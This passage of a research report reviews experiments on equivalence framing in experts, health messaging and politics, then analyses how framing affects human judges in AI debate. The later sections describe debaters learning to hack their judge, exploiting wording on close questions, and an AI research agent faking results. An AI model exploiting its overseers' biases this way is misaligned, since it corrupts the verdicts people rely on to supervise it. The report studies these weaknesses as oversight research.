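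Prospect theory predicts a difference in this direction. With the value function used earlier for the disease problem, and amounts in thousands of dollars, settling is worth about 37 to the plaintiff and going to trial about 6. For the defendant, settling is worth about −174 and going to trial about −180. Settling is better in both cases, but by a much wider margin for the plaintiff. The theory predicts the overall level of support for settlement less well, since most judges did not favour settlement even for the plaintiff.

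This experiment isn't a clean test of equivalence framing, because the two groups advised different people. The plaintiff would end up richer and the defendant poorer, whatever words the experimenters used. A judge could also think a defendant has other reasons to fight, such as discouraging future lawsuits.

#### Two closer tests

Rachlinski and Wistrich also report two experiments that are much closer to the disease problem. In the first, federal judges heard about a company that had to choose between two vaccines for an illness expected to kill 600 people. The vaccines had the same outcomes as the two programmes in the disease problem. The company chose the vaccine with the certain outcome, and a group of foreign nationals sued it after several people died. The judges had to say which vaccine was the appropriate choice.

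In the second, bankruptcy judges chose between two plans for a failing business that would otherwise leave creditors $600,000 short. One plan would pay $200,000 of the debt for sure. The other had a one-third chance of paying all of it and a two-thirds chance of paying nothing. The loss frame described the amounts that would remain unpaid.

The table shows how many chose the sure option, with philosophers and ordinary participants for comparison. The experts' *d* values are converted from the percentages.

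| Group | People | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 475 | 68% | 21% | 47 | 1.14 |
| Federal judges, vaccine | 201 | 91% | 74% | 17 | 0.73 |
| Bankruptcy judges, debt | 109 | 92% | 73% | 18.5 | 0.78 |
| First Many Labs project | 6,344 | about 64% | about 36% | about 28 | 0.60 |

The framing effect looks smaller in judges than in ordinary people when measured in percentage points, but slightly larger when measured by *d*. The two measures diverge when proportions are near 0% or 100%, and nearly all the judges chose the sure option in the gain frame. Cohen's *h* is about 0.5 for the judges and about 0.57 for Many Labs. The judges also answered different questions from the Many Labs participants, and neither experiment with judges included a comparison group of non-judges. These results therefore show that judicial experience doesn't remove the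 effect, but they don't show whether experience reduces it.

Most judges chose the sure option in both frames, so there was no reversal of preference. A legal habit of deferring to decisions already made might explain why so many chose it in the vaccine case, where the company had chosen the certain option. It wouldn't explain the bankruptcy case, in which the judges chose between two proposals.

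Neither experiment used complete descriptions. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that judges may have read "$200,000 will be paid" as a minimum, but consider framing the more plausible explanation because similar effects appear in so many settings. That argument is weak, since the descriptions were incomplete in many of those settings too. In the vaccine case, the plaintiffs' argument at the end was also worded differently for the two groups.

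#### Cases where the facts changed

The article's summary refers to eight studies with over a thousand judges, but most of these studies don't test equivalence framing as defined here. In one study, 40 California judges decided whether a consultant's new salary was "fair". Nine of the 20 judges who read that it had fallen by 7 percent with no inflation found it unfair, compared with none of the 20 who read that it had risen by 5 percent with 12 percent inflation.

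Rachlinski and Wistrich treat both as a 7 percent loss of purchasing power, but the second is a loss of about 6.3 percent (1.05 divided by 1.12 is 0.9375). That difference is too small to explain such a large gap. However, the two groups read about different economies, so the experiment tests how judges think about inflation rather than how they respond to two descriptions of one situation.

An earlier experiment with 38 administrative law judges in New York City came closer. Forty-seven percent of the judges who read about a $50 surcharge for paying rent by credit card thought it unfair, compared with 5 percent of those who read about a $50 discount for paying in cash. The two schemes are equivalent if the listed rent is $50 higher in the discount version. The 42-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with about 19 judges in each group, the true gap could be less than half that size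 or considerably larger.

### Economists and a conference fee

All of these experts answered hypothetical questions. In *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* (2007), Gächter, Orzen and colleagues observed 120 researchers making a decision with real money, without knowing they were in an experiment. The researchers, mostly experimental economists, had submitted papers to a 2006 conference in Nottingham.

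The registration fee rose by $50 after 10 July. About half the researchers read in the email accepting their papers that a discounted fee was available until that date, and the rest read that the fee would include a penalty afterwards. The amounts and the deadline were the same for everybody. The table shows how many registered early.

| Group | "Discount" | "Penalty" | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 67% (12 of 18) | 93% (25 of 27) | .045 |
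| Senior researchers | 88% (38 of 43) | 81% (26 of 32) | .51 |
| Everyone | 82% | 86% | .34 |

Gächter and colleagues conclude that junior economists, but not senior ones, are prone to framing effects. Theirs is the only one of the four main studies in which the more experienced group did better.

The result for students is fragile. If one more student in the discount group had registered on time, the *p*-value would have been about .10. The confidence interval around their 26-point gap runs from roughly 2 to 50 points, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The result for senior researchers is somewhat firmer, because their gap went the other way and its confidence interval excludes an effect of more than about 10 points in the expected direction.

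Gächter and colleagues also tested the difference between students and senior researchers directly, and it was significant in a regression that controlled for gender and location. This counts in the study's favour, although the result still depends on the behaviour of 45 students.

Even if the difference is real, expertise in economics may not be the cause. The students were training in the same field, and some probably knew the framing literature well. The senior researchers also had larger incomes and more experience of conferences. Someone who has registered for dozens of conferences knows that fees normally rise after a deadline, and learns nothing from the word "penalty". A student might take the word as a sign that the organisers disapprove of late registration. On this explanation, the students were responding to information leakage.

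### What kind of experience might help

The philosophers and the senior economists had different kinds of experience. Philosophers practise reasoning about imaginary cases, but nobody tells them afterwards whether they chose the right programme for the disease. Researchers who miss a conference deadline pay $50 more, and they face the same decision again the next year. Repeated decisions with clear consequences may protect people from framing effects better than general training does. Gächter and colleagues cite John List's 2003 work on market experience, which also suggests that experienced people are less prone to some anomalies.

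The bankruptcy judges are a mixed case. They regularly decide whether a business should continue, so the framing problem resembled their ordinary work, but they may never learn what would have happened to the creditors under the plan they rejected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback, or changing how choices are presented, may reduce framing effects more than asking people to reflect.

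An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning professionals to one of three groups. The first would study framing effects, the second would make a series of decisions and see where their answers to equivalent descriptions conflicted, and the third would do neither. All of them would then decide new cases with complete descriptions, each person seeing only one wording of each case. If the remaining effect is about 10 percentage points, as DeKay found, and everyone decided only one case, detecting that one kind of training had halved the effect would take roughly 5,000 people in each group, far more than in any expert sample described here.

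## Gain and loss appeals, and frames answered by an opponent

Most of the experiments so far gave people a neutral description and asked what they thought of it. In politics and public health, the description often comes from someone who wants people to act, and an opponent may describe the same facts the other way. Goal framing argues for an action by describing either its benefits or the losses from not acting, and it produces the weakest effects of the three types of framing.

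### One appeal in both forms

*Persuasiveness of Public Health Communication During the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives a British example. The gain-framed message says that if people stay at home, they will protect the National Health Service and people will live. The loss-framed message says that if they don't stay at home, they won't protect the service and people will die.

As in most goal framing, neither message follows from the other. They would be equivalent if each gave the risk with and without the action, because readers could then work out either message from the other. Suppose that staying at home cuts a person's risk of infection from 6 to 2 percent. One message could say that staying at home raises the chance of avoiding infection from 94 to 98 percent, and the other that going out raises the risk of infection from 2 to 6 percent. Slogans rarely include such figures, so people who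 respond differently to the two forms are not necessarily violating description invariance.

Goal framing is also more complicated than the other types, as Kühberger points out. The message can be about acting or failing to act, and the outcome it mentions can be desirable or undesirable. A campaign for a measles vaccine therefore has four versions to choose from:

| | Desirable outcome | Undesirable outcome |
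|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | If you get vaccinated, you will stay healthy | If you get vaccinated, you will avoid measles |
| Loss frame | If you don't, you may not stay healthy | If you don't, you may catch measles |

An experiment that compares the top left message with the bottom right one changes both features at once.

### What the health studies found

O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages for encouraging disease detection*, pooled 53 studies of messages that encourage people to check for a disease. Across 9,145 participants, loss-framed messages were slightly more persuasive, with a correlation of .04 between the frame and the response. They had earlier pooled 93 studies of messages about preventing disease, with 21,656 participants, and found that gain-framed messages were more persuasive, with a correlation of .03.

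Both differences were statistically significant but small, with *d* values of only about 0.08 and 0.06. A correlation of .04 is equivalent to 52 percent of people complying after one message and 48 percent after the other. The corresponding figures for the disease problem in the first Many Labs project are 64 and 36 percent.

The directions fit a theory that Rothman and Salovey based on prospect theory in 1997. Checking for a disease feels risky because a person may find one, while preventing a disease feels safe. If thinking about losses makes people more willing to take risks, loss-framed messages should work better for detection and gain-framed ones for prevention. Each does, but only slightly. The prevention result also seems to come mostly from messages about dental hygiene, where the effect was relatively large. The pooled studies showed no significant difference for safer sex, skin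 cancer or diet.

Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007) replied to the prevention results in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*. They asked in the subtitle whether all hope was lost, and answered that newer approaches made the future of message framing promising.

Later reviews give that hope limited support. One pooled 94 published studies and separated behavior from attitudes and intentions. Gain-framed messages promoted preventive action better than loss-framed ones, with a correlation of .083, or a *d* of about 0.17, which is less than a third of the effect in the disease problem. The advantage was clearest for skin cancer prevention, smoking cessation and physical activity. The skin cancer result is surprising because the earlier review had found no significant difference there. The two reviews measured persuasion differently, which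 may explain the disagreement, but the results are too unstable for a health department to use in choosing a frame for each topic.

*The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) combined 32 results from 11,814 participants and found no significant advantage for either frame. This was true regardless of how the messages phrased the outcomes, so mixing the two columns in the table above doesn't seem to explain the lack of an effect.

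Kühberger describes two more recent reviews. Ainiwaer and colleagues (2021) pooled 24 randomised trials of messages about cancer. Loss-framed messages somewhat improved detection behaviour in the short run, but the frame made no difference to attitudes or intentions. Florence and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of sustainable consumption, of which 12 favoured positive framing and 10 favoured negative framing. That split is about what chance would produce, although counting studies ignores how large each one was.

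### A test in 84 countries

The Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories that run experiments together, tested both kinds of appeal during the pandemic. *The Psychological Science Accelerator’s COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* describes the messages, which recommended four steps against the virus. The gain-framed version told people they had much to gain and could protect themselves and others by following the steps, while the loss-framed version told them they had much to lose and could endanger themselves and others by not following them.

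Dorison and colleagues (2022) then measured whether 15,929 people in 84 countries intended to follow the guidelines, what they thought of prevention policies, whether they looked for more information and how anxious they were. The frame made little or no difference to intentions, attitudes or the search for information, but the loss-framed messages increased reported anxiety.

With a sample of that size, an average difference can be measured to within about 0.03 standard deviations, so a shortage of participants can't explain the result. Inattention can't explain it either, because the difference in anxiety shows that people had taken in the messages. However, most of them had probably heard the same advice many times by then, so another message may have had little effect.

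### Why the effects are so small

In the disease problem, the gain frame makes the sure option look better and the loss frame makes it look worse. In an appeal, both frames give a reason to comply, because the gain frame describes a benefit of complying and the loss frame describes a drawback of not complying. The experiment therefore measures only how much stronger one reason is than the other. If each message raised compliance from 40 to 50 percent, the framing effect would be zero even though both messages had worked.

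The pooled results show no general advantage for the loss frame, although loss aversion predicts one. If losses count about twice as much as gains, a warning about endangering yourself should be clearly stronger than a promise that you can protect yourself. The advantage may be missing because "protect" already implies a threat. Someone who thinks of health as normal may read both messages as about a possible loss, so the change of wording wouldn't move the reference point.

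People also have opinions about smoking and vaccines before they read a leaflet, but not about two programmes for an imaginary disease. Druckman's (2001) paper on citizen competence lists strong attitudes and high personal involvement among the conditions that make equivalence framing effects less likely.

The averages may hide effects in opposite directions. According to regulatory focus theory, some people care mainly about reaching good outcomes and others about preventing bad ones. If each group responds better to the message that matches its concerns, gain and loss messages will differ little in their average effect. Framing could still be useful in campaigns, but only if campaigners can tell the two groups apart.

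### Both frames in one sentence

When an opponent answers a frame, people hear both wordings. This is the condition closest to a debate. Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, tested a minimal version of it with the disease problem. Some participants read about survival, some about mortality and some about both. The gap between the survival and mortality groups was significant and about as large as in the original experiment. Kühberger also describes the combined version, in which the sure option was that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and writes that the framing effect disappeared.

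That description is a little misleading, because the combined version had only one wording and so no gap to measure. Druckman used it as a baseline to estimate what people prefer when no single frame influences them. Suppose 70 percent chose the sure option after reading about survival, 25 percent after reading about mortality and 45 percent after reading about both. The survival wording would then have moved choices by 25 percentage points and the mortality wording by 20. Even the baseline may not be neutral, though, since the sentence mentions the survivors first. A second group that read about the deaths first would have shown whether the order matters.

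DeKay compared two complete descriptions and still found an effect of about 10 percentage points. This is compatible with Druckman's result, because each of DeKay's descriptions used the language of only one frame, while Druckman's sentence used the language of both. In DeKay's scoring system, the two halves of Druckman's sentence cancel out, so the model predicts that the sentence will favour neither option.

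Kühberger leaves open whether Druckman's participants were responding to both words ("saved" and "die") or to both numbers (200 and 400). DeKay's result suggests that the numbers alone would have removed only part of the effect.

### Counter-frames and discussion

Real opponents speak in turn, and people often talk to each other before they decide. Druckman's 2004 experiment included both. Participants worked through four problems with equivalent wordings, including the disease problem, in one of these conditions:

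- They read one frame and answered.
- They read one frame and then the same problem in the opposite frame.
- They read one frame and discussed the problem with people who had read the same one.
- They read one frame and discussed the problem in a group where others had read the opposite one.

Reading a single frame affected people's choices, as usual. The effect shrank and often disappeared when they also read the opposite frame or talked to people who had read it. It persisted more in groups where everyone had read the same frame, as one would expect, since people who have read only about lives saved have little reason to bring up the deaths. Discussion therefore seems to reduce the effect mainly by introducing the other description.

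Expertise also made people less susceptible to framing in this experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects among the philosophers and physicians in the previous section, who each read only one wording. The studies may have defined expertise differently, but the results from those larger samples are a reason not to rely on expertise to protect against framing.

Once people in the counter-frame condition have read both descriptions, the groups differ only in which one they read first, so any remaining gap is an order effect. Such effects are plausible because the philosophers' choices in one problem depended partly on the wording of the previous problem.

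It is also hard to show that a framing effect has disappeared completely. Even with 100 people reading each frame, an experiment can't distinguish a gap of zero from one of 10 points. Group discussion makes this harder because members influence each other, so their answers are no longer independent.

One of Druckman's four problems is also less reliable than the others. In this problem, from a 1988 paper by Quattrone and Tversky, people choose between economic policies that trade unemployment against inflation, described using either the unemployment rate or the employment rate. Kuehnhanss (2015) found no significant framing effect in this problem, but found an effect similar to the original in the disease problem. The disease problem is therefore the better test of whether competition removes framing effects, since competition can only remove an effect that exists.

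#### Giving reasons

Someone who judges a dispute may also have to explain the decision. Druckman's paper on citizen competence cites several experiments, published between 1987 and 1997, in which framing effects tended to disappear when people explained their choice. In another experiment, by Takemura, thinking briefly about the decision made the effect less likely.

These results conflict with the experiment on philosophers and other academics, in which telling participants to reflect and consider other descriptions made no difference. That experiment was large, so it deserves considerable weight. Perhaps writing down a reason does more than reflecting in private. People may also benefit from reading the opposite description but seldom produce it themselves, even when told to.

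Framing effects can also depend on what people think the task is. Druckman cites a 1998 experiment by Bless, Betsch and Franzen, who found the usual effect when they introduced the disease problem as medical research but none when they introduced it as statistical research. People who treat a question as a calculation may be less easily swayed by its wording, though this is only one experiment.

### When people know who is speaking

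The political scientist Paul Sniderman argues that laboratory framing problems are a poor guide to politics. The problems are complex and unfamiliar, while parties simplify political choices by telling people which side supports which policy. Voters who know which party they prefer can follow it and ignore the wording.

Druckman tested this with students who had stated their party preference about three weeks earlier. Some then answered the original disease problem. Others answered a version with party names in place of "Program A" and "Program B", so the sure option was, for example, "the Democrats' Program". The table shows the percentage who chose the sure option.

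| Label on the sure option | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 68 | 24 | 44 |
| The student's own party | 74 | 59 | 15 |

Each group had 50 to 65 students. Chance would not easily produce a drop as large as the one from 44 to 15 points. The remaining 15-point effect is not statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 32, so a substantial framing effect may have remained even with the party label.

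The party label also had a large effect. In the gain frame, 74 percent of students chose the sure option when it came from their own party, but 29 percent did when it came from the opposing party. That 45-point difference is as large as the framing effect the label was supposed to prevent. The students became less sensitive to the wording partly because they responded to the label, which didn't change how many people would live. Unlike a change of frame, though, a party's support adds information, and it can be a reasonable cue when people know what the party stands for.

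### Competing frames in politics

The broadest evidence on competing frames is *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where people encountered competing frames. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that politicians can influence citizens by framing issues, but only within limits, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars suppose.

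The overall figures cover different types of framing, so they are not estimates of equivalence framing effects. The result for competing frames is also indirect evidence, because political experiments of this kind mostly test emphasis framing, in which each side raises a consideration that the other leaves out.

Competition may therefore reduce the two kinds of effect for different reasons. With emphasis framing, the considerations can cancel out. If a message about free speech raises support for an extremist group's rally by 10 points and a message about public safety lowers it by 10, people who hear both may end up where they started, even though both messages influenced them. With equivalence framing, a reader can notice that the two descriptions refer to the same outcome and disregard the wording. That reader should then be harder to influence with a third description, whereas someone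 for whom two messages cancelled out is still open to another message from either side.

Opposing frames also need to be evenly matched to cancel out. In 2007, Chong and Druckman tested competing messages about a rally and about urban growth. They found that competition altered the influence of framing without eliminating it, and that the quality of a message mattered more than how often people heard it. In emphasis framing, the better message may contain the better reason, and people are then right to give it more weight. Equivalent descriptions contain the same facts, so if one side gains an advantage after both have spoken, it must come from the words, their order or what people infer from the speaker's choice of words.

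## Human judges in AI debate

A wording that favours one side in an election affects one result, but in AI debate the judge's verdicts also train the debaters, so a wording that wins is more likely to be used again. Any guarantee about debate therefore depends partly on an assumption about how judges answer questions.

### The judge as an oracle

Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the judge as a function:

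*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*

Here *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over answers. For a yes-or-no question, *H* gives the chance that a judge says yes. Irving, who helped propose AI debate in 2018, calls *H* the human oracle because the theory uses its answers without modelling how people reach them.

The oracle answers only small questions. In most theoretical versions of debate, the debaters repeatedly split a claim into subclaims, which produces a tree of arguments, and the judge decides a question at the end of a branch (a leaf). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater claims that a function returns the wrong value, the other defends it, and they narrow the disagreement until it concerns which version of a library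 the program uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

The debate follows one path through the tree, as a shortcut for a much larger computation, *M*, which would explore every branch and consult the judge wherever necessary. *M* is too large to run, but theorists assume that its answer would be safe to rely on, then try to show that the debate reaches the same answer. If *M* would give a wrong answer with real judges, a debate that perfectly reproduces *M* will give a wrong answer too.

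A question in *X* includes its wording, so "Is this program reliable, given that it passed 95 percent of its tests?" and the same question with "failed 5 percent" are different inputs. The definition allows *H* to answer them differently. Description invariance would be an additional assumption about people, and the experiments in this report show that it is often false.

### Few errors, in unknown places

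If judges make random mistakes, *M* can average them out by asking more questions. If they are consistently wrong about something, *M* has to find other questions that avoid the problem. Irving considers this a lot to ask and suggests the weaker condition that the oracle is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions those are.

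Irving then describes a protocol that could tolerate such errors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds whichever allowed set of answers Bob replaces.

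In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with the judges' answers. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, and use those answers to estimate the error rate. Alternatively, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by whether the system still makes progress and not by how often judges are wrong.

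Framing experiments offer a partial answer that neither of them mentions. If a question has one correct answer, and most judges say yes to one wording and no to an equivalent one, then the majority is wrong on one of the two. If this happens for 10 percent of pairs, and both wordings are equally common, the oracle is wrong on at least 5 percent of questions. Researchers can show this without knowing the correct answers. However, this gives only a minimum error rate, and the protocol needs a maximum. Irving's first option also has a gap, because experts who all read the same wording may be swayed by it in the same way.

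Dai's second objection was about where the errors fall. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, and the oracle answers questions of that kind. If Bob chooses his rule after seeing the program, he can mark every question that bears on it, and Alice can't win unless she can prove the answer herself. Bob stays within his limit because those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Irving's reply did not address this example.

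The original post does raise a related problem. The questions that reach the judge after two AI systems have trained to win are very different from those people normally receive. If wording changes the majority verdict on only 1 percent of ordinary questions, the errors may look negligible, but trained debaters could steer most of their debates towards that 1 percent. Researchers can see which questions the trained debaters produce, but they would still need to measure how often judges get those questions wrong.

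### What the safety case assumes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. They expect judges' random errors to average out during training, so they focus on systematic ones. People's judgments must have limited systematic error compared with reality, and a model that simulates the judges must have limited systematic error compared with people's judgments.

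A framing effect can make the first claim false while the second remains true. If people approve a program more often after reading about the tests it passed, a model that imitates them well will do the same. Checking the model against human verdicts would not reveal the problem. A model that ignored the wording would match those verdicts less closely, even though it might be a better judge.

For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. In other subjects, they would check whether judges fall for known biases. They acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has identified, and that it is unclear how much systematic error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument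 to secure.

They also hope that questions about AI research will provoke less moral and emotional bias than other topics, which seems reasonable. But research reports contain many percentages that an author can state in two ways, so this kind of framing may be as common there as in other topics.

The sketch mentions framing once, in a footnote about the papers that the agent writes. A paper might use "suboptimal framings" that a debate about whether the paper contains false claims would miss. Those framings would affect people who read the paper afterwards, whereas a frame inside the debate affects the verdict.

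*Cognitive Science*, a page by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of these researchers worked, lists human error as a research priority. It suggests, among other things, weighting judges by their confidence, pooling several judges, letting them discuss a question and giving them more time. The page also loosely describes stability as the requirement that small changes in inputs should not produce drastically different outputs, and proposes experiments on how small perturbations affect debates with human participants. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on this question. Rewording a question without changing its content would be a very small perturbation of this kind.

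### A worked example

Nobody has measured an equivalence framing effect in a debate, so the following calculation is an illustration. It uses the effect of *d* = 0.60 that the first Many Labs project found for the disease problem. Multiplying by π/√3 converts this to a difference of about 1.09 in log odds.

Suppose a judge has to choose between side A and side B, and that each of two equivalent wordings accounts for half of the effect. The wording that favours A then adds about 0.54 to the log odds of choosing A, and the other wording subtracts the same amount. For a judge who would otherwise be at 50 percent, the log odds start at zero, and

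1 / (1 + *e*^−0.54) ≈ 0.63

The judge therefore chooses A 63 percent of the time with one wording and 37 percent with the other. For a judge who starts at 95 percent, the wording changes this only to about 97 or 92 percent. The table also shows how often A would win a majority vote of 101 judges who decide independently after reading the same wording.

| Support for A without a frame | One judge, wording for A | One judge, wording for B | Majority of 101, wording for A | Majority of 101, wording for B |
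|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 37% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 60% | 72% | 47% | over 99% | 24% |
| 70% | 80% | 58% | over 99% | 94% |
| 80% | 87% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 97% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

Adding judges reduces error on lopsided questions. When 80 percent of judges favor A, the wording might sway a single judge, but the majority chooses A either way. On close questions, adding judges makes the framing effect worse. A single judge goes against the frame 37 percent of the time, but the majority of 101 judges almost always follows it.

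A large panel reports what most people would say after reading a particular wording. When support without a frame is between 37 and 63 percent, the two wordings produce different majorities, and adding judges does not change this.

The borrowed effect may be too large, because much of it seems to come from sure options whose descriptions leave out half of the outcome. DeKay found an odds ratio of 1.84 when the descriptions were complete. On an evenly balanced question, a single judge's chance of choosing a given side would then be about 58 percent under one frame and 42 percent under the other, and a majority of 101 judges would still side with the frame about 94 percent of the time.

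Giving each wording to half of the judges would expose the problem. If 50 people read each version of the evenly balanced question, about 32 in the first group and 18 in the second would choose A. A gap that large would be statistically significant in roughly four out of five such panels. The combined vote would be close to 50 percent, so the designers could see that the question is unresolved. Detecting a 10-point gap as reliably would take nearly 400 judges per wording, so a developer would probably have to look for it across many questions rather than in each one.

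### What stability limits

Stability, another condition in debate theory, sounds as if it should deal with framing. It comes from prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, a debater could argue that a very large number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and asserting that none contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be practically impossible. The honest opponent then knows that one of the assertions is false but can't say which.

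In the new protocol, Alice (the prover) splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob (the estimator) gives a probability for each one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she can't tell where he has gone wrong, she gains little. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until they reach a question for the judge.

Bob can defeat a dishonest argument by giving many subclaims slightly low probabilities, but this could also defeat an honest argument that needs every one of them to be certain. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend too delicately on their parts. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for any such pattern of errors,

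probability that the main answer changes ≤ ρε

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the main claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of those favourable studies would leave only half of all studies in favour. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25 percent chance of being overturned and the majority disappears every time, so ρ is 4. An argument with 20 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 20, because a 1 percent chance of error in each step can add up to a 20 percent chance that the conclusion fails.

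Their July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. The error came from defining stability by conditional probabilities, and the corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

Stability concerns how the main answer changes when the probabilities of the subclaims change. It doesn't limit how much those probabilities change when someone rewords a question without changing its content; that depends on the judges.

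The two interact. If judges answer each subclaim correctly 95 percent of the time, a ρ of 4 limits the error in the main answer to 20 percent. If a hostile wording reduces their accuracy to 92 percent, as in the worked example, the limit rises to about 33 percent. When judges are evenly divided on a subclaim, stability provides no guarantee with either wording.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to make the protocol useful. Without it, an honest Bob can still beat an incorrect argument, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims. But for this guarantee, they treat the judge's answer in the last round as the truth. If the wording makes that answer wrong, Bob does best by predicting the wrong answer.

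The last round also carries the largest reward. With a ρ of 4 and two levels of subclaims before the final question, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/64, or about 0.016. If Bob assigns the final question a probability of 50 percent and Alice's wording raises the judges' figure to 63 percent, she gains 0.13 on average in that round alone. Bob can remove her gain by learning to predict the effect of her wording, but the debate's result then reflects how judges answer when Alice chooses the wording.

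### When debaters choose the words

The worked example suggests that trained debaters should pay most attention to wording when a question is close, because that is when it can change the verdict. It also suggests that a debater with a weak case should try to steer towards close questions, since favourable wording gains 13 points on an evenly balanced question but only about 2 or 3 when judges are 95 percent sure.

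Some evidence from AI judges supports the worry that debaters will learn to exploit their judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker model to judge debates between stronger ones, and the researchers concluded that hacking the judge is "the default outcome" of debate training unless something restricts the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words per contribution prevented this hacking. Such limits should be less effective against equivalence framing, because "5 percent failed" is just as short as "95 percent passed".

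Punishing false statements wouldn't help either, since both wordings are true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make the general point in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose how to frame true claims and what order to present them in.

An opponent can counter the framing by restating the fact in the other wording. Druckman's experiments on counter-frames suggest that this would shrink the effect and might remove it. But on a close question, even a smaller effect may decide the outcome. If the restatement halves the effect in the worked example, a single judge sides with the first wording about 57 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 judges does so about 91 percent of the time.

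Only some protocols let the opponent restate anything. In an ordinary debate, both sides write arguments, so the opponent can restate the other side's claims. In prover-estimator debate, Alice supplies the material that the judge checks in the last round, while Bob supplies only probabilities. A version for human judges could let Bob write a second description of each final question, with half of the judges reading Bob's description and half reading Alice's. Alternatively, under Irving's marking rule, Bob could mark questions where he expects the wording to mislead people, up to his limit.

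### What experiments with human judges have measured

The experiments mostly test whether debate helps people find the right answer. Their results also give a rough idea of how evenly balanced the answers seem to judges when they decide, and so of how much framing could affect their decisions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was an early success. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters at New York University, debated and judged questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of the human debates, compared with 74 percent of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for a randomly assigned answer. In 91 percent of cases, the judge had started with a probability between 45 and 55 percent. Debate therefore moved judges far from 50 percent, where framing has the most influence.

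Judges who were more than 90 percent confident tended to be overconfident. The researchers also classified the reasons for the 24 wrong verdicts in debates. The honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46 percent of them, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38 percent. The researchers attributed only 8 percent, or about two debates, to rhetoric and style, but a judge swayed by the choice between equivalent wordings might have left no sign of it.

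Later results are less impressive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent among those who judged a debate alone, but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51 to 49 percent.

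These figures are weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than the title suggests. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher after debate, but with 92 and 80 people in the two groups, the margin of error is about 15 points. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve.

If a typical judge in such a debate has about a 58 percent chance of choosing the right answer, framing could easily decide the result. But accuracy could also average 58 percent if nearly all judges got some questions right and nearly all got others wrong, and wording would then matter less. Researchers would need many judges for each debate to distinguish these two cases.

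Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining judges. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43 to 63 percent, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 46 to 65 percent. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (63 percent before and 62 percent after). Judges who were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. Relying on confident judges would exclude many close questions and so should reduce the influence of framing, unless favourable wording also makes people more confident.

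#### How judges deal with what they already believe

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right three quarters of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received research suggestions from the model, but these didn't help. Accuracy was 73 percent with the suggestions and 74 percent without.

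On average, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. This experiment involved no debate, but it suggests extra time and effort may not correct a first impression. If a description first makes an option sound good, judges may look for more reasons to like it.

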